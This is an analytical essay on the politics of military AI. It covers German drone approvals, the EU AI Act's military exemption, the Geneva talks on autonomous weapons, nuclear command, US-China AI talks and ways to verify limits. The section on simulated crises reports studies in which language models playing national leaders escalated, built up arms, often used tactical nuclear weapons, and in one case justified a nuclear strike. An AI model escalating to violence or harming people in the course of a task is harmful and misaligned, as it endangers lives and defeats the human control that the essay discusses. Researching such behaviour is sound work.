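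The same power can delay fielding by years, as an earlier case shows. In 2018 the committee approved a lease of Israeli Heron TP drones, which can carry missiles, but did not approve the missiles. The Social Democrats, then part of the government, refused in December 2020 to arm the drones and asked for more debate. The next coalition agreed to arm them, and the committee released the money in April 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Supporters had wanted the missiles to protect German patrols in Afghanistan and Mali, but by then the troops had left Afghanistan. The ministry used part of the delay to write principles for armed drones, but these were ready in 2020, so writing them did not cause the last two years of the delay.

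### Why the EU's AI Act does not apply

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and sets strict duties for others, but Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether an army or a private company operates them. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and according to the act's preamble, international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

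The exemption depends on how a system is used. If a company sells image-recognition software to farmers to count sheep and to an army to find vehicles, the act can apply to the sale to farmers but not to the army's use. A system that a police force borrows from the army for ordinary policing would come under the act.

The EU can still set conditions when it pays. In 2021, the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on a law governing the European Defence Fund, which supports joint weapons research. The law bars the fund from financing lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control over strikes against people, but expressly permits funding for early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures. Like the Pentagon's exemptions, it favours defence, but a member state can still develop the excluded weapons with its own money.

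### Does control slow fielding or improve it?

Germany's armed drones are the clearest example of a parliament delaying a weapon, but such delays are unusual. Congress more often complains that the Pentagon moves too slowly, and both versions of the 2027 bill would speed up some uses of AI. British parliamentary scrutiny has produced better arguments and perhaps better internal rules, but it is not known to have delayed any weapon. Most American reporting duties have probably neither delayed weapons nor produced better arguments or rules so far. A weapon can enter service while officials are still writing the report, and the report has no effect unless somebody acts on it.

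The better evidence for improvement comes from the permanent bodies that legislators create. The independent test office, for example, has examined far more weapons than a committee could. Defence depends more on reliability than attack does, so it probably gains more from such a body, but no study has measured the gain.

But creating a body does not guarantee it staff, as Hegseth's cuts to the test office and the civilian-harm teams showed. A legal minimum number of funded posts would be harder to undo. The Senate's bill for 2027 includes a report on how far the department has carried out its own policy on civilian harm.

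## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

A parliament can bind only its own country's armed forces, so a state that restricts autonomous weapons by law may face a rival that does not. A treaty could bind both states. Governments have discussed limits on these weapons in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years developing an "instrument", without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

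### A convention that works by consensus

The CCW has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. Its rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols, and a state that joins must accept at least two of them. The protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers banned a weapon that no army had yet used widely, and the leading military powers joined it.

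Under the consensus rule, one government can block a protocol that the other 127 want. But the rule also helps keep powerful states in the talks, because they know nobody can outvote them.

The parties held three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016 and then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. In 2023 the parties asked it to formulate elements of an instrument by 2026 "without prejudging its nature". This wording let supporters of a treaty and supporters of voluntary guidelines work on the same text. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that he had chaired 30 days of formal meetings over three years (transcript in the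 United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

### Which weapons the draft covers

The draft has two tiers: states should not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict, and they should regulate the rest. A drone that attacks any heat source in a town would belong in the first tier, and a warship's close-in gun in the second. Existing law already forbids weapons that cannot tell soldiers from civilians, so most new rules would have to come from the second tier.

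The group's December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes the systems it covers as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained on 4 September 2026 that under the final version a system counts because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon is covered if the attackers have specified only a class of targets and the weapon chooses among them, but not if they have chosen the particular enemy formation it strikes.

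Directive 3000.09 uses almost the same definition but makes exceptions for many defensive weapons, whereas the group considered and rejected definitions based on purpose. An airfield gun and a loitering munition therefore fall into the same category in Geneva if both can pick their own targets. The duties an instrument places on that category would determine whether it slows defence more than attack.

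In the debate on human control, recorded in another United Nations transcript, Singapore's delegate raised this problem in response to a proposal that would have required people to be able to act on their judgement throughout a system's operation. He said that air defences face threats that arrive within seconds, too fast for any human to intervene meaningfully. Israel objected to the phrase "human judgment and control" because it could suggest continuous control, and argued that people can also exercise judgement when they design a system, plan a mission or switch a weapon on. The final text refers to "control and human judgment" instead.

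The ICRC holds that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in each attack, but not always the weapon itself. An airfield gun with a short, fixed range could meet this standard even if its operator has no time to approve a shot. A new rule setting this standard would probably burden attack more than defence, as would the ICRC's reading of existing law.

### What the September session removed

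On 3 September, In den Bosch circulated a revised draft with a day and a half of talks left. Switzerland called it the minimum basis for moving forward, and Canada said it could accept the text as it stood, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The United States and Russia welcomed the progress but wanted more changes.

The Washington Post, relying on documents and three unnamed people, reported that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours on the final day revising the document behind closed doors. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* summarises that report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also names the two countries. At the preparatory meeting a week later, Austria complained that "a few delegations" had made fundamental changes at the last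 minute, and Ireland and Norway listed further losses.

The table shows the main requirements that are missing from the final text. The examples are illustrations and do not come from the draft.

| Missing requirement | Example for a drone that hunts military vehicles |
|---|---|
| Predictable and reliable behaviour | Tests show how often it attacks the wrong vehicle |
| Explainable and traceable decisions | Investigators can find out why it attacked a bus |
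| Human review of targets that AI identifies | A person looks at the vehicle before the drone strikes |
| Legal review after a modification | Lawyers examine new software that adds vans to its targets |
| Human approval of material changes to the mission | The drone cannot widen its search area by itself |

The group also deleted references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons. The last two rows of the table matter most for pace, because an army could change a weapon's software every few weeks and still follow the agreed text without a new legal review, unless other law requires one.

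The clause on predictability had already disappeared once. In January, Human Rights Watch asked the group in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) to restore wording under which a weapon's effects should be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". By June similar wording was back in the chair's draft. The final text keeps a weaker requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. "Adequately predictable" was vague too, but the earlier wording also covered reliability, which testers know how to measure.

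The American reasons were mainly legal. The US delegate said the text should state legal principles accurately and make clear when something is not a legal principle. In den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations did not think the terms in one paragraph were agreed terms of humanitarian law or had a shared meaning. The objection is fair because no treaty defines how predictable a weapon must be. But the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI include traceability and reliability, and NATO's include explainability as well. Washington therefore seems to accept these standards as policy it can revise but to resist them in a document that could become law.

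Russia argued that each state should choose its own forms and methods of human control. Neither government has publicly explained why it opposed human review of targets that AI identifies. If the requirement had covered air defence, it would have been unworkable for the reason Singapore gave. But for planned strikes on buildings, it would have added little to what Israel and the Pentagon say they already do.

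The two countries had some support from other states. Britain and Canada backed American wording on which law applies, and Israel wanted the text to refer only to humanitarian law because broader wording might bring in obligations from other branches of law. Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, accepted the report on the understanding that it creates no new obligations and does not require anyone to share source code or training data. Outside auditors would often need that code and data to find out why a system failed.

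### Why governments disagree about a treaty

The United States argues that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons and prefers guidelines to a treaty. Russia, India and Turkey support this position (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the American position had hardened over six months. Washington formally approached at least six governments to seek support for its view of the draft. It has also long argued that autonomy can help forces obey the law, as in its *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020).

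Russia's delegate said through an interpreter that there were "no convincing arguments" for further restrictions, and Russia expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm. India worries that a treaty could stigmatise the technology or hold back legitimate research, and points out that countries face different threats. Israel stresses that the agreed elements do not settle what form an instrument should take.

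China's position is less clear. At the preparatory meeting it supported developing new rules by consensus, and press accounts do not list it among the countries that openly opposed a treaty in November. Its earlier proposals would ban only "unacceptable" weapons, which it described as lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features, hardly any would qualify, so China could support such a ban without giving up much.

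Supporters of a treaty reply that further discussion will not settle the remaining disputes. Austria fears that each country will interpret the law in its own way, and New Zealand wants common standards that last. The UN human rights office, quoted by Anews, warns that unless states prohibit weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals could obtain them. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) wants any treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as warships.

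During one week in March 2026, the number of states that wanted to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. By September it had reached 76, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of the convention's parties.

Resolutions on autonomous weapons have won larger majorities in the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote but cannot bind states on such matters. The first passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4. The United States voted for it and for its successor in 2024, but in 2025 it joined Russia, Israel and three others in voting against. In October 2026, 163 states backed a new resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee, by the ICRC's count. That is more states than belong to the CCW, because every UN member can vote. Voting for the resolution also commits a state to less than supporting binding rules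 does, which partly explains why 163 states backed it when only 76 had asked for negotiations by September.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's five-yearly review conference ran from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency that relays Reuters. Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or would have accepted one, according to LB.ua, although it relies on AI-guided drones to defend itself.

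Some delegations would not accept a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument, so the conference compromised and agreed to "develop" one, its president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group has two years to develop the instrument and will also recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews. The parties must then decide by consensus what to do with the recommendation, which means that the states that blocked a treaty mandate in 2026 can still prevent a treaty in 2028.

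Much else is still undecided. Thöni said that the group would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. The group could restore the requirements that disappeared in September, but any state can object again.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. She admitted it fell short of the secretary-general's goal of a treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, called the mandate "watered-down", and Human Rights Watch complained that it set out no steps towards adopting rules. Campaigners had asked for a year of negotiations (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Brazil's ambassador said technology was moving faster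 than diplomacy.

The result is close to what the opponents of a treaty asked for in September. The United States wanted several more years, with extra sessions and subgroups on legal and technical issues. India wanted enough time for structured deliberation, and Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. The American delegate also suggested that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law to these weapons. This would be a confidence-building measure, like the one France has proposed for weapon reviews.

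### Other forums

Several other initiatives cover military AI more broadly. They move faster than the CCW, partly because nobody has to accept a legal duty.

| Forum | Who has joined | Main content | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM summits | About 60 states in 2023 and again in 2024; 35 in 2026 | General commitments to responsible use | No |
| US-led Political Declaration (2023) | More than 50 states, without China or Russia | Legal reviews, senior oversight, testing throughout service, a way to switch systems off | No |
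| NATO principles (2021) | All NATO members | Six principles, including reliability, traceability and the ability to intervene | No |
| CCW instrument | Open to all 128 parties | Prohibit some autonomous weapons, regulate others | Undecided |
| Treaty outside the CCW | Only states that want it | Could include a ban on weapons that target people | Yes |

REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started. China and the United States both endorsed the first summit's declaration, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the second, in Seoul in 2024, and neither country endorsed the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed that one. The Dutch defence minister told Reuters there that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", since each wanted responsible limits but feared restricting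 itself while adversaries did not.

The Political Declaration addresses auditing more directly than the Geneva text. It calls on states to document their military AI so that their own defence personnel can audit it, and to test it throughout its life. NATO's principles matter because allied forces operate together and may have to rely on one another's systems. But each government judges its own compliance with both documents, and neither creates an outside inspector.

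Supporters of a treaty could also stop waiting for consensus. Panama has suggested using Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. The 70 parties that wanted negotiations in September would be enough to call one, though the conference would probably still have to adopt the protocol by consensus. Negotiating outside the convention would remove that requirement. South Africa, which supports negotiations, warns that this would split the work between rival forums. Singapore says a binding treaty without the states that build these weapons would "hardly be considered effective".

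### The landmine precedent

In 1996 the CCW's parties agreed by consensus to restrict landmines but not ban them. Canada then invited governments that wanted a ban on anti-personnel mines to negotiate a separate treaty, which 122 states signed 14 months later. More than 160 eventually joined, but the United States, Russia, China and India did not.

The ban nevertheless seems to have influenced some countries outside it. Open trade in anti-personnel mines almost ended, and the United States used hardly any after the 1991 Gulf War. Countries that joined the ban destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013, though clearance work and the end of several wars also contributed. Stigma plausibly caused part of the change, but nobody can say how much.

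The effect was weakest where armies most needed mines. Russia laid huge minefields in Ukraine, and in 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they would leave the mine-ban treaty. They argued that they could not give up a useful defence while Russia kept it. Mines mostly help the side that holds ground, so the ban weakened a state that expected an invasion more than one that might invade.

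### A rule without the leading powers

No treaty on autonomous weapons exists, so claims about how one would affect the offence-defence balance are predictions. A treaty would not directly restrain an attacker that refused to join. It could make autonomous weapons harder to buy if producing countries joined and banned exports, but export bans would probably work less well than they did for mines. An army can make an ordinary drone hunt for targets by adding a commercial chip and software, neither of which has to come from an arms manufacturer.

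Whether the treaty would hurt the states that obeyed it depends on which weapons it banned. The ICRC's proposal would allow guns that shoot down missiles and drones, so it would weaken air defence less than defence against infantry. In a hypothetical example, a defender sends 100 drones against small groups of advancing soldiers, and jamming cuts the link to 40 of them before their pilots have chosen targets. Of the other 60, 30 hit. If the defender let the 40 jammed drones search for targets by themselves and a quarter of them hit soldiers, it would have 40 hits in total. A defender that obeyed the ban when its attacker did not would therefore lose a quarter of its hits. Russia's attacks on foot in Ukraine are much like the attack in this example.

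The loss would be smaller if the defender controlled its drones through fibre-optic cables, or if drones that searched for targets on their own often attacked the defender's own troops. A ban that covered only long-range weapons would also weaken a defender less, but it would restrict retaliation. Payne's warning about one-sided restraint is therefore strongest for a broad ban and weak for one that leaves defensive weapons alone.

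A treaty could still change conduct through norms, as the landmine ban seems to have done. Leading powers might avoid a weapon that their allies had outlawed, especially if those allies refused to help them use it. But the blinding-laser ban suggests that these powers give up a weapon most readily when they expect little benefit from it, and several of them now expect a great deal from autonomy.

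Norms also depend on people finding out about violations. A buried mine is evidence once somebody finds it, but investigators can seldom tell from a drone's wreck whether a pilot or the software chose the target. To find out, they would need the weapon's records, and the requirements the group dropped in September included one for traceable decisions.

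## Nuclear command and US-China arrangements on military AI

The United States opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva, but it has repeatedly promised that humans will control its nuclear weapons. The promise is easy to make because no president wants a machine to start a nuclear war. But rivals can't easily check whether the United States is keeping it, and a mistake could kill millions of people, so weak oversight matters more in nuclear command than in any other use of military AI.

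### Finding hidden weapons

Nuclear powers keep part of their forces on mobile launchers and submarines so that enough weapons survive a first strike for them to retaliate. AI could help a rival find these weapons, which could give their owner a reason to fire early. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how drones might watch launchers for long periods while software combines information from many sensors almost in real time. Sensors placed across narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could detect submarines on their way to patrol.

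Horowitz doubts that such a strike would be practical. Suppose a drone spots a launcher and a missile needs 15 minutes to reach it. A launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres by then, an area of about 314 square kilometres, although roads would narrow the search. The attacker would have to follow every launcher at once and keep sending new positions to its missiles while the defender tried to hide the launchers. Underwater, small uncrewed vehicles have little power and communicate poorly, so they would struggle to track a submarine.

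A disarming strike also fails if even a few launchers survive. If a state has 50 launchers and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, five survive on average and the chance that none survives is about 0.5%. Even at 98% per launcher, the attacker destroys all 50 only about 36% of the time. These figures are invented, and real failures would not be independent, because one decoy could fool every sensor. The defending state doesn't know the attacker's success rate, and might fire early out of fear of an attack that would have failed.

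AI may also help the side that is hiding its forces. Lonergan cites the analyst Edward Geist, who argues that AI could improve military deception and act as a "fog of war machine". For example, software could schedule the movements and radio traffic of dummy launchers so that they look like a real unit. Nuclear deterrence would then hold because attackers could not trust what they saw.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make the more extreme claim that the prospect of a rival building superintelligent AI could tempt a great power into a preventive strike. Lonergan thinks it would be hard in practice to deter such a project with threats, because a government would struggle to define the point at which it would act, or to recognise when a rival had reached it. A rival that built such a system would still have to fit it into its armed forces.

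### Errors in the decision to launch

AI could also distort the decision to launch. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system, which did not use machine learning, reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Horowitz worries that a trusted AI system might lead a government to employ fewer watch officers, or make those officers less inclined to doubt a warning. Engineers would also have to train the system on simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones. An enemy or a third party might also feed it false signals.

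Redundancy is the main technical protection against false alarms. American warning centres compare data from satellites, which detect the heat of a launch, with data from radars, which detect the missile itself. In a hypothetical example, the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and a sensor that never misses an attack gives a false alarm on one day in 100,000. When the sensor gives an alarm, the probability of a real attack is only about 9%. If a second, equally accurate sensor with unrelated faults also gives an alarm that day, the probability rises above 99.9%.

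The second alarm adds this much evidence only if the two sensors fail independently. If one AI program combined the data from both sensors before an officer saw either, a fault in the program could produce both alarms. Crews therefore need access to each sensor's readings. In November 1979, screens at North American Aerospace Defense Command showed a massive Soviet attack because an exercise scenario had got into the live system. Staff checked the sensors directly and found no sign of an attack.

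Leaders' caution is another reason to doubt the gloomier predictions. Horowitz argues that leaders want to keep control over escalation and that armed forces dislike giving up control of their most destructive weapons. In 2016, for example, the general in charge of American bombers said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21. War plans already allow for sudden conventional defeat, so planners would not find a faster war entirely new.

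Russia is the main exception. By most accounts, its Soviet-era Perimeter system would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Such a system could reduce the pressure on leaders to launch on an uncertain warning, because retaliation would follow even if they waited. But if it malfunctioned, there might be no senior officer to stop it. Russia is also developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo. President Putin described it in 2018 and said in October 2025 that it had passed a test. A weapon that can wait at sea for long periods is hard to destroy in a first strike, but it has no crew to notice if something goes wrong.

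A conventional war could also affect nuclear forces if conventional and nuclear forces share a command network. An attacker might bomb a headquarters to stop conventional missiles, and the other side might think it was losing its ability to retaliate with nuclear ones. Targeting software would avoid such a site only if its data identified the site's nuclear role, which governments try to keep secret.

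Nobody has measured any of these effects on stability.

### Language models in simulated crises

Experiments provide evidence on the narrower question of how language models behave when they play national leaders. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues conducted the first prominent study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each game, copies of one model ran eight fictional countries for 14 turns. On each turn they chose from 27 kinds of action, from sending messages to launching a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The games began in peace, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2 and Llama-2-Chat, with ten games for each combination of model and starting situation.

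All five models escalated at some point, often unpredictably, and tended to build up their arms. Nuclear attacks were rare. They were most common with GPT-4-Base, a version without the usual training to be helpful and avoid harm, which ended one of its explanations for a nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it."

Kenneth Payne, who warned against one-sided restraint, tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Random accidents could make an action more violent than the one chosen.

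At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear attack was rare. No model gave in or withdrew, though models sometimes reduced the violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than they secured compliance. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a time limit, because it became much more aggressive as the deadline approached.

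The 95% figure comes from 20 of 21 games. With so few games, sampling error alone could put the underlying rate anywhere from about 76% to nearly 100%. The design may matter more than the sample size, because a game that rewards territory held at a deadline gives a losing player a reason to gamble, and the tournament had no human players for comparison. The result would be firmer if another team reran the games with different rules for winning and found something similar.

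Other experiments suggest that models' behaviour in wargames depends heavily on the set-up. In 2025, Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter greatly reduced escalation in an existing language-model wargame by adding two simple, non-technical interventions. They concluded that calls to keep such models out of national security work were premature. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario significantly affected their answers.

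None of these games can predict what a state would do. A model playing a president has no family at risk, no generals who might refuse an order and no allies to consult. Its training text includes novels and strategic theory, so its choices may follow the pattern of a story that builds to a climax. The games are more useful for showing how a model might behave as an adviser. If a deadline or a change of wording makes a model recommend much more violence, a government should know that before its staff ask the model for options during a crisis. The danger then depends on whether officials question the advice, and automation bias could make them less likely to do so.

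### Promises of human control

Nuclear powers have made several promises about human control, but the promises do not cover the same things.

| Date | Who made the commitment | What humans must control | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States | All actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use | Policy review |
| 2022 | United States, Britain and France | Much the same actions | Joint paper for a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
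| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Statements after a meeting |
| December 2024 | US Congress | Carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons | Statement of policy in a law |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Military decisions that involve AI | Spoken account by a US official |

The 2022 American wording is the widest because it covers "informing" a decision, which includes early warning. The wording Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima covers only the decision itself, so software could detect an attack, judge it to be real and recommend a response, provided that a leader gave the order. A leader with three minutes to decide and no other source of information would have very little control in practice.

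In the defence act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. It named the checks on whether an order is genuine and the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human actions. Only Congress can change this text, whereas a president can rewrite a policy review. However, the text is a statement of policy that sets no penalty and requires no testing. A bill introduced in 2023 would have denied federal money to any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it did not pass.

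These commitments are all rules, and none provides for outside auditing. Lonergan adds that the United States and China have struggled to agree on what human control means for weapons that use AI. One government might require a person to approve each launch, while another might accept a plan that a person approved years earlier.

### The incident channel and the Shenzhen meeting

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they met again in September 2026, in the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade talks. Later that month, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a separate channel to help defuse serious AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the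 announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but it is unclear whether it did. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that Trump's next meeting with Xi would "advance" the dialogue, and that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The two presidents discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Reports by the Chinese state news agency, Reuters and the American broadcaster VOA do not mention a separate session of the dialogue, so the governments may be counting the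 summit as the meeting.

The next day, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters report. He also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Read strictly, the first version could rule out the close-in guns that both navies use to stop missiles, while the second would permit almost any autonomous weapon as long as a person had ordered the operation.

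China's account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, but does not mention military decisions. It also reports a plan for a "relationship of strategic stability". In context, this means steady relations generally, which is the loose use of the term that Acton complained about. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding on military decisions did not appear in any written statement. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that by late November neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

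Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an enemy does. He expects commanders under wartime pressure to rely on AI recommendations unless there are clear rules on which decisions people must make. He also thinks researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Such scenarios would help negotiators decide what to prohibit.

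Officials have yet to decide what the incident channel is for. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests it might carry warnings about AI agents that break into the other country's computer systems. Each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to tell each other, and they would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks, and says anything affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

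The officials in charge of the talks may not be the ones needed in an emergency. Bessent runs the US Treasury, and China's commerce ministry described the September talks as part of trade negotiations. Neither department commands submarines or missile-warning centres. If a Chinese radar misidentified an American research drone as an attack, a message sent through economic officials could easily arrive too late.

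Past crises also suggest that having a channel does not guarantee that the other side will answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and Beijing refused. Soviet and American leaders used their hotline during the 1967 Middle East war, but both had an interest in explaining their ships' movements. China has often suspended military contacts when it is displeased, which is when American officials most want them.

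VOA reports that Chris McGuire, formerly of the US National Security Council, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that US-China relations can support. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still sees the dialogue as a useful confidence-building measure.

### What a rival could check

Arms control has depended on objects that inspectors can count. After the 1991 START treaty, American workers cut old B-52 bombers into pieces and left them in the open so that Russian satellites could photograph them. Inspectors cannot count software in satellite images, and a government can change it overnight. They could study the code, but they might also learn which signals the system fails to detect and tell their own country's missile designers.

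Lonergan cites work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on why some technologies are easier to regulate by treaty than others. Much depends on whether military and civilian uses look alike and how deeply the technology is built into the economy. AI is hard to regulate on both counts. An inspector looking for forbidden targeting software might have to search computers that also handle pay, maintenance and secret war plans.

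States could demonstrate a system instead of opening it to inspection. One side might invite foreign officers to watch its warning software respond to 100 simulated launches and confirm that it sends no order without a person's approval. This would prove that the tested version can obey this limit under test conditions. But by the rule given earlier for flawless trials, 100 successes show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%, and the version in service could be different.

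Sealed logs would help settle disputes after an incident. In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep protected records of how people controlled each attack by a remotely operated weapon. A state could prove a record's age without revealing its contents by using a cryptographic hash, a mathematical procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code. The state calculates the code on the day of the event and gives it to its rival. If a dispute arises, the state releases the record and the rival recalculates the code. Changing a single letter of the record would produce a completely different code, so a match shows that nobody has altered the record since that day.

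A match does not show that the record was true when the state made it. A government could seal a false log or withhold an embarrassing one. If it included each entry's code in the next entry, deleting an entry later would visibly break the chain. Sensors that write directly to the log would make forgery harder, but outsiders would need to inspect the sensors.

Limits on hardware are easier to confirm than limits on software because inspectors can see the hardware. Two states could require a physical switch between warning computers and launch equipment, or keep warheads away from uncrewed aircraft. An inspector who finds no cable between the computers and the launchers has better evidence than a promise about code. But the state might install a cable after the visit, and the inspection could reveal the command system's layout. Counting AI chips would help less with these systems, since a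 small program that recognises launches could run on ordinary computers.

Advance notice of a missile test or an exercise with armed drones gives a duty officer an innocent explanation for an alarming signal, although it proves nothing about software. The notice only helps if it reaches the right person. In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a research rocket launched from Norway and thought it might be an American missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crews, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated.

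### The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

Because verification is so hard, Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, which would depend on it less. The agreement would create a forum where states share information about military systems that use machine learning. He thinks it could build on existing US-China talks about maritime incidents and reduce the risk that an accident leads to escalation.

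His model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the American and Soviet navies negotiated after years of dangerous encounters. In May 1967 an American destroyer, USS *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. Under the 1972 agreement, ships watching the other side's fleet had to keep a safe distance, and crews could not aim guns or missiles at passing ships to simulate an attack. The navies had to warn of dangerous exercises and use agreed signals to explain their manoeuvres. They exchanged complaints through naval attachés and met every year to discuss them.

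The agreement did not limit how many ships either side could build, so neither gave up military strength. It also needed no inspectors, because a captain could see a violation and photograph it. Dangerous encounters became less common afterwards. Better political relations in the early 1970s probably helped, but the navies kept meeting after relations worsened.

| Question | Ships in 1972 | Autonomous systems |
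|---|---|---|
| Can the other side see a violation? | Yes, if a ship comes too close or aims its guns | Only the movement, not whether software caused it |
| Who answers for it? | The captain | An operator, commander or programmer who may be far away |
| Can the two sides signal on the spot? | Yes, with flags, lights and radio | Only if the system recognises the signal |
| Do both sides know what the agreement covers? | Mostly | They would have to agree on what counts as autonomous |

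A version for autonomous systems would therefore work best if it regulated behaviour that crews can observe. It could set a minimum distance between uncrewed and crewed vessels, require advance notice of areas where armed drones will operate autonomously, and establish a warning signal that every system must recognise and respond to by turning away. The signal rule would address Deeks's scenario, in which an underwater vehicle fails to recognise a warning shot. Nobody would need to inspect the code to identify a violation, because a vessel that failed to turn away would have broken the rule whatever the cause.

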